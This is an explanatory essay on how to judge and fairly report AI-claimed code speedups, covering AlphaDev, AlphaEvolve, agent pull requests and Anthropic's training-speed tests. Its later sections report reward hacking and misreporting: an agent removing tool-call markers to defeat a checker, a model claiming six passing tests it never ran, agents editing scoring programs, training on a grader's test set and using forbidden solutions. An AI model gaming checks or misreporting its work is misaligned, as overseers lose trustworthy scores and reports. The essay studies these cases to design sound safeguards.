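| Defect repaired | Turning on a compiler optimisation that someone forgot | Repair only the defect and time the result. Would the authors accept the change as a bug fix? |
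| Known technique applied | Merging seven small kernels into one | Find a description that is older than the run, and make the change from that description alone |
| Known techniques newly combined or tuned | Finding better block sizes for a matrix multiplication | Find a source for each part but none for the combination, and see how far an ordinary tuning tool gets |
| New algorithm | Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications | Search for an earlier method with the same steps, ask specialists, and compare with the best method they know |

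The merged kernel is a real case from KernelBench-Verified. PyTorch's eager mode calculates one version of GELU, a function used in many neural networks, with seven kernels. Each kernel reads its input from main memory and writes its result back. GPT-5.5 wrote one kernel that reads the data once, does all seven steps and writes only the final result. This kernel ran 8.5 times as fast and used about half the memory. The gain is legitimate, but programmers have merged kernels this way for years and PyTorch's compiler does it automatically, so it belongs in the second row of the table.

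Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, tried a version of the tuning test. They collected 121 runs in which evolutionary systems improved programs for mathematical and competitive programming problems. From the mathematical runs, they took programs written partway through and tuned the numbers in each one with Bayesian optimisation, a standard automatic method for choosing settings. With only 24 attempts per program, this improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases they could also compare the tuned program with the best program from the whole run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13.

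The later part of those runs had therefore done little that a tuning tool couldn't do. The study scored solution quality, not running time, so the proportions may not hold for faster code. A reviewer can easily apply the same test to a speedup by tuning the settings of an earlier version from the run with an ordinary tool and measuring how much of the final speedup appears.

An overlooked optimisation can be a repaired defect, a known technique, or sometimes a new combination or setting that ordinary tuning would have found, but it can't be a new algorithm. It must also have been available to the baseline's developers. If they wrote their code in 2015 and the technique dates from 2022, they didn't overlook it, though later maintainers may have.

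Anthropic's own website provides a typical example. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), Anthropic's engineers and Claude made the site and its desktop app about three times as fast in a two-week sprint. Among other faults, the page could freeze for about a second when it highlighted a finished block of code, because of the em dash. If a reply contained even one character outside a basic set of Western letters and symbols, the browser stored the whole reply in a wider format, which made highlighting much slower. A twenty-line change fixed the defect. A human engineer could have made the same repair, but nobody had found the problem.

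### "An expert could have done that"

Some people say that such a gain doesn't count, and they are partly right. They argue that any expert who had looked at the code would have made the change in an afternoon, so the speedup measures how badly people had neglected the code and reveals nothing about the system that fixed it. The size of the gain does depend on how slow the code was to begin with, and there would have been no 6× gain in the earlier example if whoever wrote the original code had been more careful.

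The reply is that finding the change was most of the work. Plenty of programmers know that an unusual character can slow down text processing, but they would still have to notice that it is happening on this page. A change is also easy to call obvious after seeing it. A fairer test would give an expert the starting code and a fixed number of hours, but not the answer, and see what they find.

Experts are expensive, too, which is why so much slow code exists. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* argues that performance work used to require rare skills, so only the largest or most profitable projects could justify it, and that its cost has now fallen by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* gives a further reason for slow code in science, which is that funding and careers often depend more on new results than on maintaining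 software. A slow program may be one that nobody was paid to improve. Speeding it up saves its users the same amount of time whether or not somebody could have done it earlier.

Finding an overlooked optimisation can support the claim that an AI system is useful, because the time saved is real. It can also support the claim that the system is cheap, if the search and review together cost less than an expert would have charged. One good find is not enough to support the claim that the system is thorough. To test this, an evaluator could plant ten known inefficiencies in a large program and count how many the system repairs.

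A speedup that comes from fixing a defect with a known technique doesn't support a claim that the system is inventive, however large the speedup. It is also a poor guide to future gains. Once the agent has made a program 24× faster and it runs in one second, the defect is gone, and another 24× speedup would require the program to finish in about 0.04 seconds. The agent may well find similar faults in other neglected programs, but a company that has just cleaned up its slowest code should expect less from the next round.

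The room for improvement varies between workloads. Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of time that seven AI workloads spend on operations people had not already optimised heavily. For a large language model answering questions, the share was 8.9 per cent, and they estimate that generated kernels would save roughly 1 per cent of the total time. For a recommendation system, the share was 58.2 per cent and the estimated saving 8.6 per cent. They conclude that transformers, the networks behind language models, are the worst available target because people have already optimised them so heavily.

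Even well-maintained code can contain overlooked optimisations. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds' AI Code Improved* reports on a change to the Linux kernel that Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote with Claude Code. The change speeds up small reads when many processor threads read the same file. An engineer at Meta reworked the code and measured large gains with 64 threads, though the kernel's developers were still discussing the design. Thousands of programmers have worked on Linux, so neglect is a less convincing explanation for the gain. But Torvalds knows the kernel better than almost anyone, so the AI doesn't deserve all the credit.

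### AlphaDev's sorting routines

The best-known claims of new algorithms are harder to classify than repaired defects. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a system that learned by trial and error to write short sorting routines directly in processor instructions. One routine sorts three items with 17 instructions, one fewer than the standard version. DeepMind reported speedups of up to 70 per cent for very short lists and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000 items. A widely used C++ library adopted the routines.

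For three items, the old code at one point found the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. The smallest must therefore be A or B, so the code can skip the comparison with C and use one fewer instruction.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items is best described as a tuned version of a known algorithm, because the order of its comparisons comes from a sorting network, a kind of algorithm that people had studied for decades. Programs that search for the shortest sequence of instructions for a small task date back to the 1980s. Later in 2023, the programmer Cassio Neri published an even shorter routine for three items. AlphaDev's was still a good result, because the library's maintainers had presumably looked at that code many times, so the baseline was strong, and because a small saving in a sorting routine reaches a great many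 programs.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 numbers in the result. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

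AlphaEvolve found the method indirectly. It made 15 changes, by DeepMind's count, to a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimisation, and the improved program found the 48 multiplications. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system improved the best known result for 14 sizes or types of matrix multiplication.

Critics soon pointed out that 48 was not a new low. Shmuel Winograd had described a suitable trick in 1968. It replaces two multiplications with one, plus two products that the program can reuse:

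$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1 + b_2)(a_2 + b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2$$

Each of the 16 numbers in the answer now needs two multiplications of its own, which makes 32. The products of the a's are the same across each row and those of the b's are the same down each column, so the four rows and four columns add two multiplications each. The total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. A refinement from 1970 needs only 46.

Winograd's trick relies on a₂b₂ being equal to b₂a₂. That holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so his method doesn't work when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, as Strassen's does, so a program can divide a huge matrix into 16 blocks, divide each block again, and save one multiplication in 49 at every stage. The criticism doesn't refute the narrower claim that no earlier method that also worked on blocks had used fewer than 49 multiplications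 for 4×4 complex matrices. AlphaEvolve's method therefore passes the test for a new algorithm, but a headline that omits the condition about blocks is wrong.

Other researchers soon improved on it. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) appeared about a month later and removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the remaining operations to 204 additions, subtractions and scalings.

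The method is not necessarily faster on a computer. For a single pair of 4×4 matrices, the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations in total. The improved new method takes 48 multiplications and 204 additions, or 252 in total. It saves operations only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far more operations than adding them. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the number of operations for N × N matrices then grows roughly as N to the power 2.792. For Strassen's method, the power is about 2.807.

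That difference is so small that it takes a very large matrix to make up for the extra additions. If a program divides the matrices all the way down to single numbers, the two totals are approximately:

$$\text{48 multiplications: } 7.375\,N^{2.792} \qquad \text{Strassen, with 15 additions per step: } 6\,N^{2.807}$$

These become equal when N is about a million. The 2026 paper includes variants that use fewer operations, but similar refinements exist for Strassen's method. The paper reports no measured gain in running time and leaves such experiments for future work. AlphaEvolve's best-known algorithm is therefore new but has no demonstrated speedup.

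Google used AlphaEvolve to choose how to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel that helps train its Gemini models, and reported a 23 per cent speedup of the kernel and a 1 per cent cut in training time. If the first figure means 1.23×, the kernel took up about 5 per cent of the training time. Dividing a matrix into blocks is the same technique that computer makers applied to matrix300 around 1990, but AlphaEvolve found better block sizes than Google's engineers had. The gain therefore comes from tuning a known technique, and it was measured against a strong baseline. The result is less inventive than the 48-multiplication algorithm but much more valuable to Google.

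### A library that an agent wrote over many rounds

Claims of new algorithms are rare. More often, someone reports that an agent has written code that runs faster than an established library. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, the data scientist Max Woolf (2026) describes asking agents to write machine-learning tools from scratch in Rust and then to keep making them faster. The tools included UMAP, a method for reducing data with many variables to a few. Woolf reports speedups of between 2× and 20×, depending on the task.

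The wording of the request made a difference. When Woolf asked for code that was as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.5 changed a few settings, gained little and stopped. Woolf then told it to measure a "True Performance Baseline" before changing anything, to make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast, and never to hack the benchmarks. The model reached the target and kept going. Woolf also ruled out Rust's unsafe code, which switches off some of the language's protections against memory errors, and accepted that this might make the code slower.

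The baseline in that instruction is the agent's own code from just before the round began. Four rounds of 1.5× speedups make the code about five times as fast as its first draft. If that draft took five times as long as the established library, the agent has only matched it. A comparison with the library needs the same data, accuracy and hardware. Woolf published the prompts and benchmark results, so readers can check which comparison each figure refers to.

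At least some of the ideas came from Woolf, who asked the agent to use a faster library for linear algebra and another for instructions that process several numbers at once. A report on what the agent can do should separate these known techniques from the changes the agent thought of on its own.

Luu describes a less successful case, in which an agent spent a month improving a program that searches text for patterns, using a public benchmark as its guide. The program fitted that benchmark closely and did badly elsewhere until the agent learned there was also a held-out benchmark. The program's held-out results then became acceptable, but Luu still sees no particular reason to choose it over a well-tested program that it doesn't beat.

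### What developers leave out of their reports

Most faster code comes with a much shorter explanation than Woolf's. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,260 pull requests, or proposed code changes, meant to improve the performance of open-source software. Coding agents had submitted half of them, and the other half showed no sign of AI involvement.

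More than 80 per cent of the agents' pull requests, and of the people's, offered some evidence that the change worked, such as a benchmark or an argument from the code. Of those with evidence, only 50.9 per cent of the agents' and 52.4 per cent of the people's gave a number for any performance measure. Nearly six in ten of all the pull requests gave no number. Peng and colleagues found the numbers with an automatic text search, so they may have missed some in screenshots or linked pages. In a check of 88 pull requests where the search had found a number, it was wrong in 11.

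Reports of drawbacks were even harder to find. Caching usually makes a program faster by using more memory. Peng and colleagues looked at 96 pull requests that used caching or a similar technique and reported a gain in speed or data access. Only 17 also reported higher memory use. Kernel writers face the same trade-off. In KernelBench-Verified, 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

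Agents now report benchmarks more often. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6 per cent of the agents' pull requests that offered evidence used a benchmark as the main evidence. A year later the share was 60.1 per cent, slightly above the 58.7 per cent for people. Peng and colleagues didn't rerun the benchmarks, and they warn that agents may have learned to write convincing reports without measuring any better.

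In the study, agents and people made similar kinds of changes. In both groups, about a third of the changes concerned the use of memory and about a fifth the choice of algorithm. Agents used 44 of the 59 optimisation patterns in the researchers' catalogue, and people used 43. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned from human code where to look, and so "reproduce human blind spots". Most of these gains are probably known techniques, but the study can't rule out that an agent invented something. Its catalogue contains only known patterns, so a new algorithm would have ended up under the nearest known pattern or among the 177 pull requests without an agreed label.

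### Wording a fair report

A reader can judge a legitimate gain from four pieces of information, along with the inputs it covers and any extra memory it needs.

The report should first identify the baseline by program, version, settings and number format. It should also give the speedup over both the starting code and the best available alternative.

The report should then state whether the gain came from a weak baseline, an overlooked optimisation or a new algorithm. If more than one contributed, it should give the speedup factor for each and the order in which the reviewer measured them.

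The search cost should include failed runs, computing time and the hours that people spent on prompts and review. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), for example, AlphaEvolve improved a program that looks for better theoretical limits on matrix multiplication, and each version took about five hours to test on a GPU. It also helps to know what a simpler search would have found for the same money. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems.

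A report of a speedup should list the prior art that was checked, such as papers, patents, other libraries and later versions of the same program. Language models are trained on much of this material, so an idea that surprises the reviewer may come from the training data. The report should say "We found no earlier use in these sources" rather than just "new", so that readers can test the claim.

For the 24× example, a fair report could read:

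> The agent's version takes 1 second on the test data. The original takes 24 seconds, and the best existing version, a tuned library, takes 2. Correcting a build setting gave a 6× speedup, a published caching technique gave 2×, and a different method for the main calculation gave 2×, measured in that order. The new version uses 30 per cent more memory. The agent's 400 attempts cost $900, and an engineer spent 12 hours checking the result. Two specialists searched the research literature and three similar libraries and found no earlier use of the method.

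If the build setting had been the only change, one sentence would be enough to describe the gain: "The agent found a wrong build setting, and correcting it made the program six times as fast." The finding would still be worth publishing, particularly if other projects might have the same setting wrong.

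## When AI speeds up the code that trains or runs AI

AI companies also use their models to speed up kernels, training programs and the software that turns a language model into an agent. The checks are the same as for any other code. But the agent may be able to edit part of the system that scores it, and readers are likely to take the speedup as evidence of how fast AI development is accelerating.

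### Changing the tool or changing the measure

An agent that rewrites its own editing tool is doing ordinary engineering, and an outside test can show whether the new tool helps. If the agent also rewrites the test, no one can tell from the new score how much each change contributed.

Suppose an agent improves the software it runs on and also replaces the timer. The evaluator times both versions of the software with both timers:

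| | Original timer | Agent's timer |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| New software | 8 s | 2 s |

The agent could report a 5× speedup, from 10 seconds to 2, by timing the old version with the old timer and the new version with the new one. If the evaluator uses the same timer for both versions, the speedup is 1.25×, whichever timer it is. The other factor of four comes from the new timer, which makes the old version look faster too.

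The agent's timer could still be the more accurate of the two, but the scores aren't enough to show that. The evaluator needs outside evidence, such as each timer's reading for a program that waits exactly five seconds.

One objection is that a system that is not allowed to change its measure is stuck with any faults in it, and earlier sections described plenty of faulty measures. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose a change, but have a person test and adopt it between runs. The evaluator must then rescore the earlier versions, which takes time but keeps the results comparable.

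### An agent that rewrites its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. For most changes to real software, nobody can produce such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding benchmark, so its evidence of improvement is only as good as the benchmark.

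Their system starts with a single agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short program with two tools. One tool runs commands and the other views and overwrites files. The language model never changes, but the program around it does:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
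3. The parent edits its own code to add that feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers used, up from 20 per cent. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real bugs. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the fairer measure, because the system selected the winning agent for its score on those 50 tasks.

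Most of the new features were known techniques. The agent could now view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Extra attempts use more computing power, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from better tools.

The gains also appeared outside the search, unlike many of those in Zhao and colleagues' study of self-improving code agents. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original's 20.0. When Zhang and colleagues used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5.

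In a control experiment, the original agent made all the edits. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the better tools helped the full system rewrite itself. A single SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems can change more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. These changes can be legitimate as long as the final score comes from a test the system can't alter, because a bad search procedure wastes time but doesn't make a poor agent pass that test.

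### The agent that removed the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case, it reported six passing tests that it had never run.

To detect these false reports, the agent's code added markers to the record of every real tool call. A separate checker then searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. It got the full 2 only if the checker found no false reports and the model used tools every time the agent called it.

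Over 150 rounds, the system produced two promising agents. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67. Its code kept better records of tool use and deleted a false report when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues considered this a partial but honest solution.

Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, its parent had replaced the markers with a different record format. In outline, the change was:

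```
Before                          After

run the tool                    run the tool
record the call with markers    record the call without markers
```

With no markers in the record, the checker had nothing to find, but the model could still invent tool calls. The instructions prohibited changing the markers, so the edit broke a stated rule and defeated the purpose of the score. Yet it looks like routine tidying, with a comment beside the new code that reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", and a reviewer who didn't know about the checker might have approved it. The edit doesn't show whether the agent meant to escape detection, and the system would have kept such a high-scoring version either way.

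Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agent, but the checker depended on markers that the agent's code produced. Evaluators need to protect everything the score depends on, not only the final scoring program. The process that runs the tools could have kept its own record, out of the agent's reach. If that process had counted 40 tool calls while the agent's record contained no markers, the evaluator would have known that the score was void.

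Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score less often when the checking code was hidden, but the researchers give no rates. In one documented case, a self-modifying agent disabled the measure used to evaluate it, but a single case is too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Locking the scorer and the data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents interfere with a score. The agents had to improve programs that predict credit risk, classify images, or judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each agent could edit a folder that also contained the scoring program and the test data.

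The researchers tried two protections, separately and together. One calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring program kept outside the folder. The other stopped the training program from reading the test data. They first tested the protections with a script that deliberately attacked both, then with agents told only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted attack on the scorer | Scripted attack through the test data | Agent runs with a compromised score |
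|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
| Clean scorer | Never succeeded | Always succeeded | 0% |
| Blocked test data | Always succeeded | Never succeeded | 50% |
| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | 0% |

Every attempt in the agent runs involved the scoring program rather than the test data, so a clean scorer would have been enough for these agents. But an evaluator rarely knows in advance which of the two an agent will exploit, and Mythos Preview did train on a grader's test set in one of Anthropic's tests.

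The 50 per cent rate is a poor guide to current systems. Atinafu and Cohen used two small, older models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. They also counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt, and a weak model might make such an edit without any plan. Both models had the same 50 per cent rate, and the runs were split equally between two agent designs, so the same figure would result if one design always edited the scoring program and the other never did.

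With a clean scorer, the median agent run took 25 to 31 per cent longer, whether or not test data was also blocked. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two protections together added only about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to extra rounds of evaluation and checking. An increase of 30 per cent would add about four days to a two-week search, but a search guided by a false score may have to start again.

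The detectors produced no false positives in the control runs. With no protection, the reported score differed from the reference score in seven of 120 control runs with TinyLlama and four of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these runs inconclusive because nothing else suggested tampering. The file-access logger ran in the same process as the task, so it could miss files that another program opened. Restrictions enforced by the operating system would be safer than a log.

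### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model using only a CPU, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. An expert's solution made the program four times as fast, which Anthropic estimates would take a person four to eight hours.

Model averages have risen quickly, according to Anthropic's system cards and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*:

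| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 3× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.53× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.91× |

Anthropic describes this as a move "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year". In a footnote, it warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because the size of the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers the comparisons of models with each other and with a person doing the same task more informative.

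The comparison between models is fair because they all started with the same code. On average, Mythos Preview's speedup was about 1.5 times that of Opus 4.6. The comparison with people is weaker because it shows how long a person takes to reach 4×, not the largest speedup they could reach. In Anthropic's kernel test, 4× represents about one hour of human work and 200× about eight. If speedups in the training program also came that quickly after a slow start, an expert with another day could get well beyond 4×. Still, the model achieves a much larger speedup than Anthropic expects from a skilled person in a working day.

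The Mythos Preview average leaves out the flagged runs, including those with the moved-computation exploit described earlier. Anthropic also had people check the highest-scoring runs, a sensible precaution because a few very large false speedups can distort an average, as they did with CUDA-L1.

### Why frontier training doesn't become 52 times faster

The hardware limit on speedups applies here too. If the new version does the same arithmetic on the same processor at the same precision, a 52× speedup is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2 per cent of the processor's top speed. A small, unoptimised program can easily be that inefficient, but a company that spends large sums on GPUs has good reason to optimise its training code. If that code already reaches 40 per cent of top speed, it can become at most 2.5× faster without a change to the arithmetic, processor or precision.

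A lower-precision number format or a method that needs less arithmetic could exceed this limit. But either would have to work for a very large model spread over many GPUs, and a test on one ordinary processor can't show that. For comparison, Google reported that a kernel improvement by AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Even a real 52× speedup in training wouldn't make AI development 52 times as fast. Suppose training runs take up half of the time needed to develop a model. If they became 52 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, the whole process would speed up by

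$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/52} \approx 1.96$$

Amdahl's law applies here too. At Anthropic, for example, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

Faster work by researchers also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimates that this raises the overall rate of progress by less than 2×, partly because promising ideas still need large experiments, which use a lot of computing power. It thinks the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the rate of progress. These are rough estimates based on people's impressions, and Anthropic suspects that the real productivity gain is somewhat below 4×.

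Results from small experiments may not carry over to larger models either. In one Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

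### One model, two kernel scores

The score on Anthropic's kernel test is the best speedup from a set of runs, while the score on the training test is an average, so the two aren't comparable. The kernel scores also depend on the scaffold, Anthropic's word for the software around the model that manages its tools and attempts.

| Model and scaffold | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 252× |
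| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, standard | 399× |

Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced when it used the standard scaffold, but its 427× result with the experimental scaffold beat the best result of the newer Mythos Preview. Anthropic took this as a sign that its usual tools were limiting the model. Each result depends on both the model and the scaffold, so neither is a property of the model alone.

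The difference looks even larger when measured in estimated human effort. Anthropic equates a 200× speedup with about eight hours of expert work and a 300× speedup with about 40. By that measure, the same model did slightly less than a day's work with one scaffold and more than a week's with the other, although the second kernel was only 2.2 times as fast as the first. Late gains take people a long time, so a modest difference in speed can represent many hours of work.

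The best score, like the best of repeated timings, tends to improve with more attempts, so the average or median is a better estimate of a single run's score.

In two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 also consistently used solutions that the task explicitly forbade. Anthropic had found the same problem with Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts, and an automatic review by Claude caught it in Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't believe that the problems found by this review change the overall picture of the model.

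### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which agents' contributions can be compared with people's. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs, and the fastest to reduce its prediction error to a set level holds the record. In an April 2026 note, METR examined 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

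Mythos Preview's 52× speedup is larger than the one these contributors achieved in almost two years, but the two programs had different amounts of room for improvement. The NanoGPT figure also depends on the starting point. METR cites two estimates that start from the original GPT-2 training in 2019. One is a 707× reduction in running time on the same hardware, and the other is a reduction in cost of about 75×.

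With help from Claude Code, METR's researcher sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adapted techniques gave 3.0×, and ideas invented during the speedrun gave 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas account for about a seventh of the gain. One record's 30 per cent speedup came mostly from a newly released PyTorch feature. Most of the human progress came from known techniques, so using them is not a good reason to dismiss an agent's work.

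Four of the records credit both an AI agent and a person. METR rated these contributions as shallow to moderate, with imported or adapted ideas. It also found them similar to other recent records. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

Station, one of the four agents, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called `window_size`, which people had missed for months. This is a repaired defect in the previous section's terms, though it was in code that many competitors were trying to speed up.

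It is hard to know how much credit the agents deserve. METR notes that the agents' training data may contain earlier speedrun code or papers with the same ideas. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents it from getting credit for older records, but it could still have learned the next idea from a paper. The contest records also don't show how much people directed the agents, how many attempts failed, or how much compute the successful runs used.

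An unpublished task avoids part of the contamination problem. One of Anthropic's outside testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution had never been published. The model rediscovered four of the solution's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the task had a clear score and quick feedback, which makes it easier to automate than much of AI research.

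Small contests can also produce methods that work at a much larger scale. The model in the speedrun has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), while METR puts frontier models at more than 100 billion. Yet Muon, a training method from the third record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Each method still needs its own test at full scale, because Muon's success doesn't show that the methods behind the other 76 records would also work there.

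METR's anecdotes about autonomous contributions also include the programmer Andrej Karpathy's 2026 autoresearch runs, which sped up nanochat, his program for training a small chat model. The runs show that an agent can find improvements in a real training program, but an anecdote is weaker evidence than a contest in which people and agents compete on the same terms.

### When a contribution turns out smaller

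Even when a result is real, the AI system may have contributed less to it than people first thought. In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, people there made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it unclear who had contributed what.

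Anthropic describes these cases only in general terms, so outsiders can't check them. It also admits some selection bias because it looked only at positive claims, an approach that will find overstated contributions but miss any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the finding to support its conclusion that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A company may want its model to look impressive, but it may also prefer not to cross a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

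Developers can settle credit more easily if they record, as they work, who chose the problem, who suggested the method and who wrote the code. They can also test how much the instructions contributed by giving the same ones to an older model. If it gets the same speedup, the person who wrote the instructions probably deserves much of the credit. They can also give the new model only the goal and see whether it finds the method by itself. If it doesn't, "The model implemented an engineer's idea and cut training time by 8 per cent" would be a fairer report than "The model discovered a way to speed up training".
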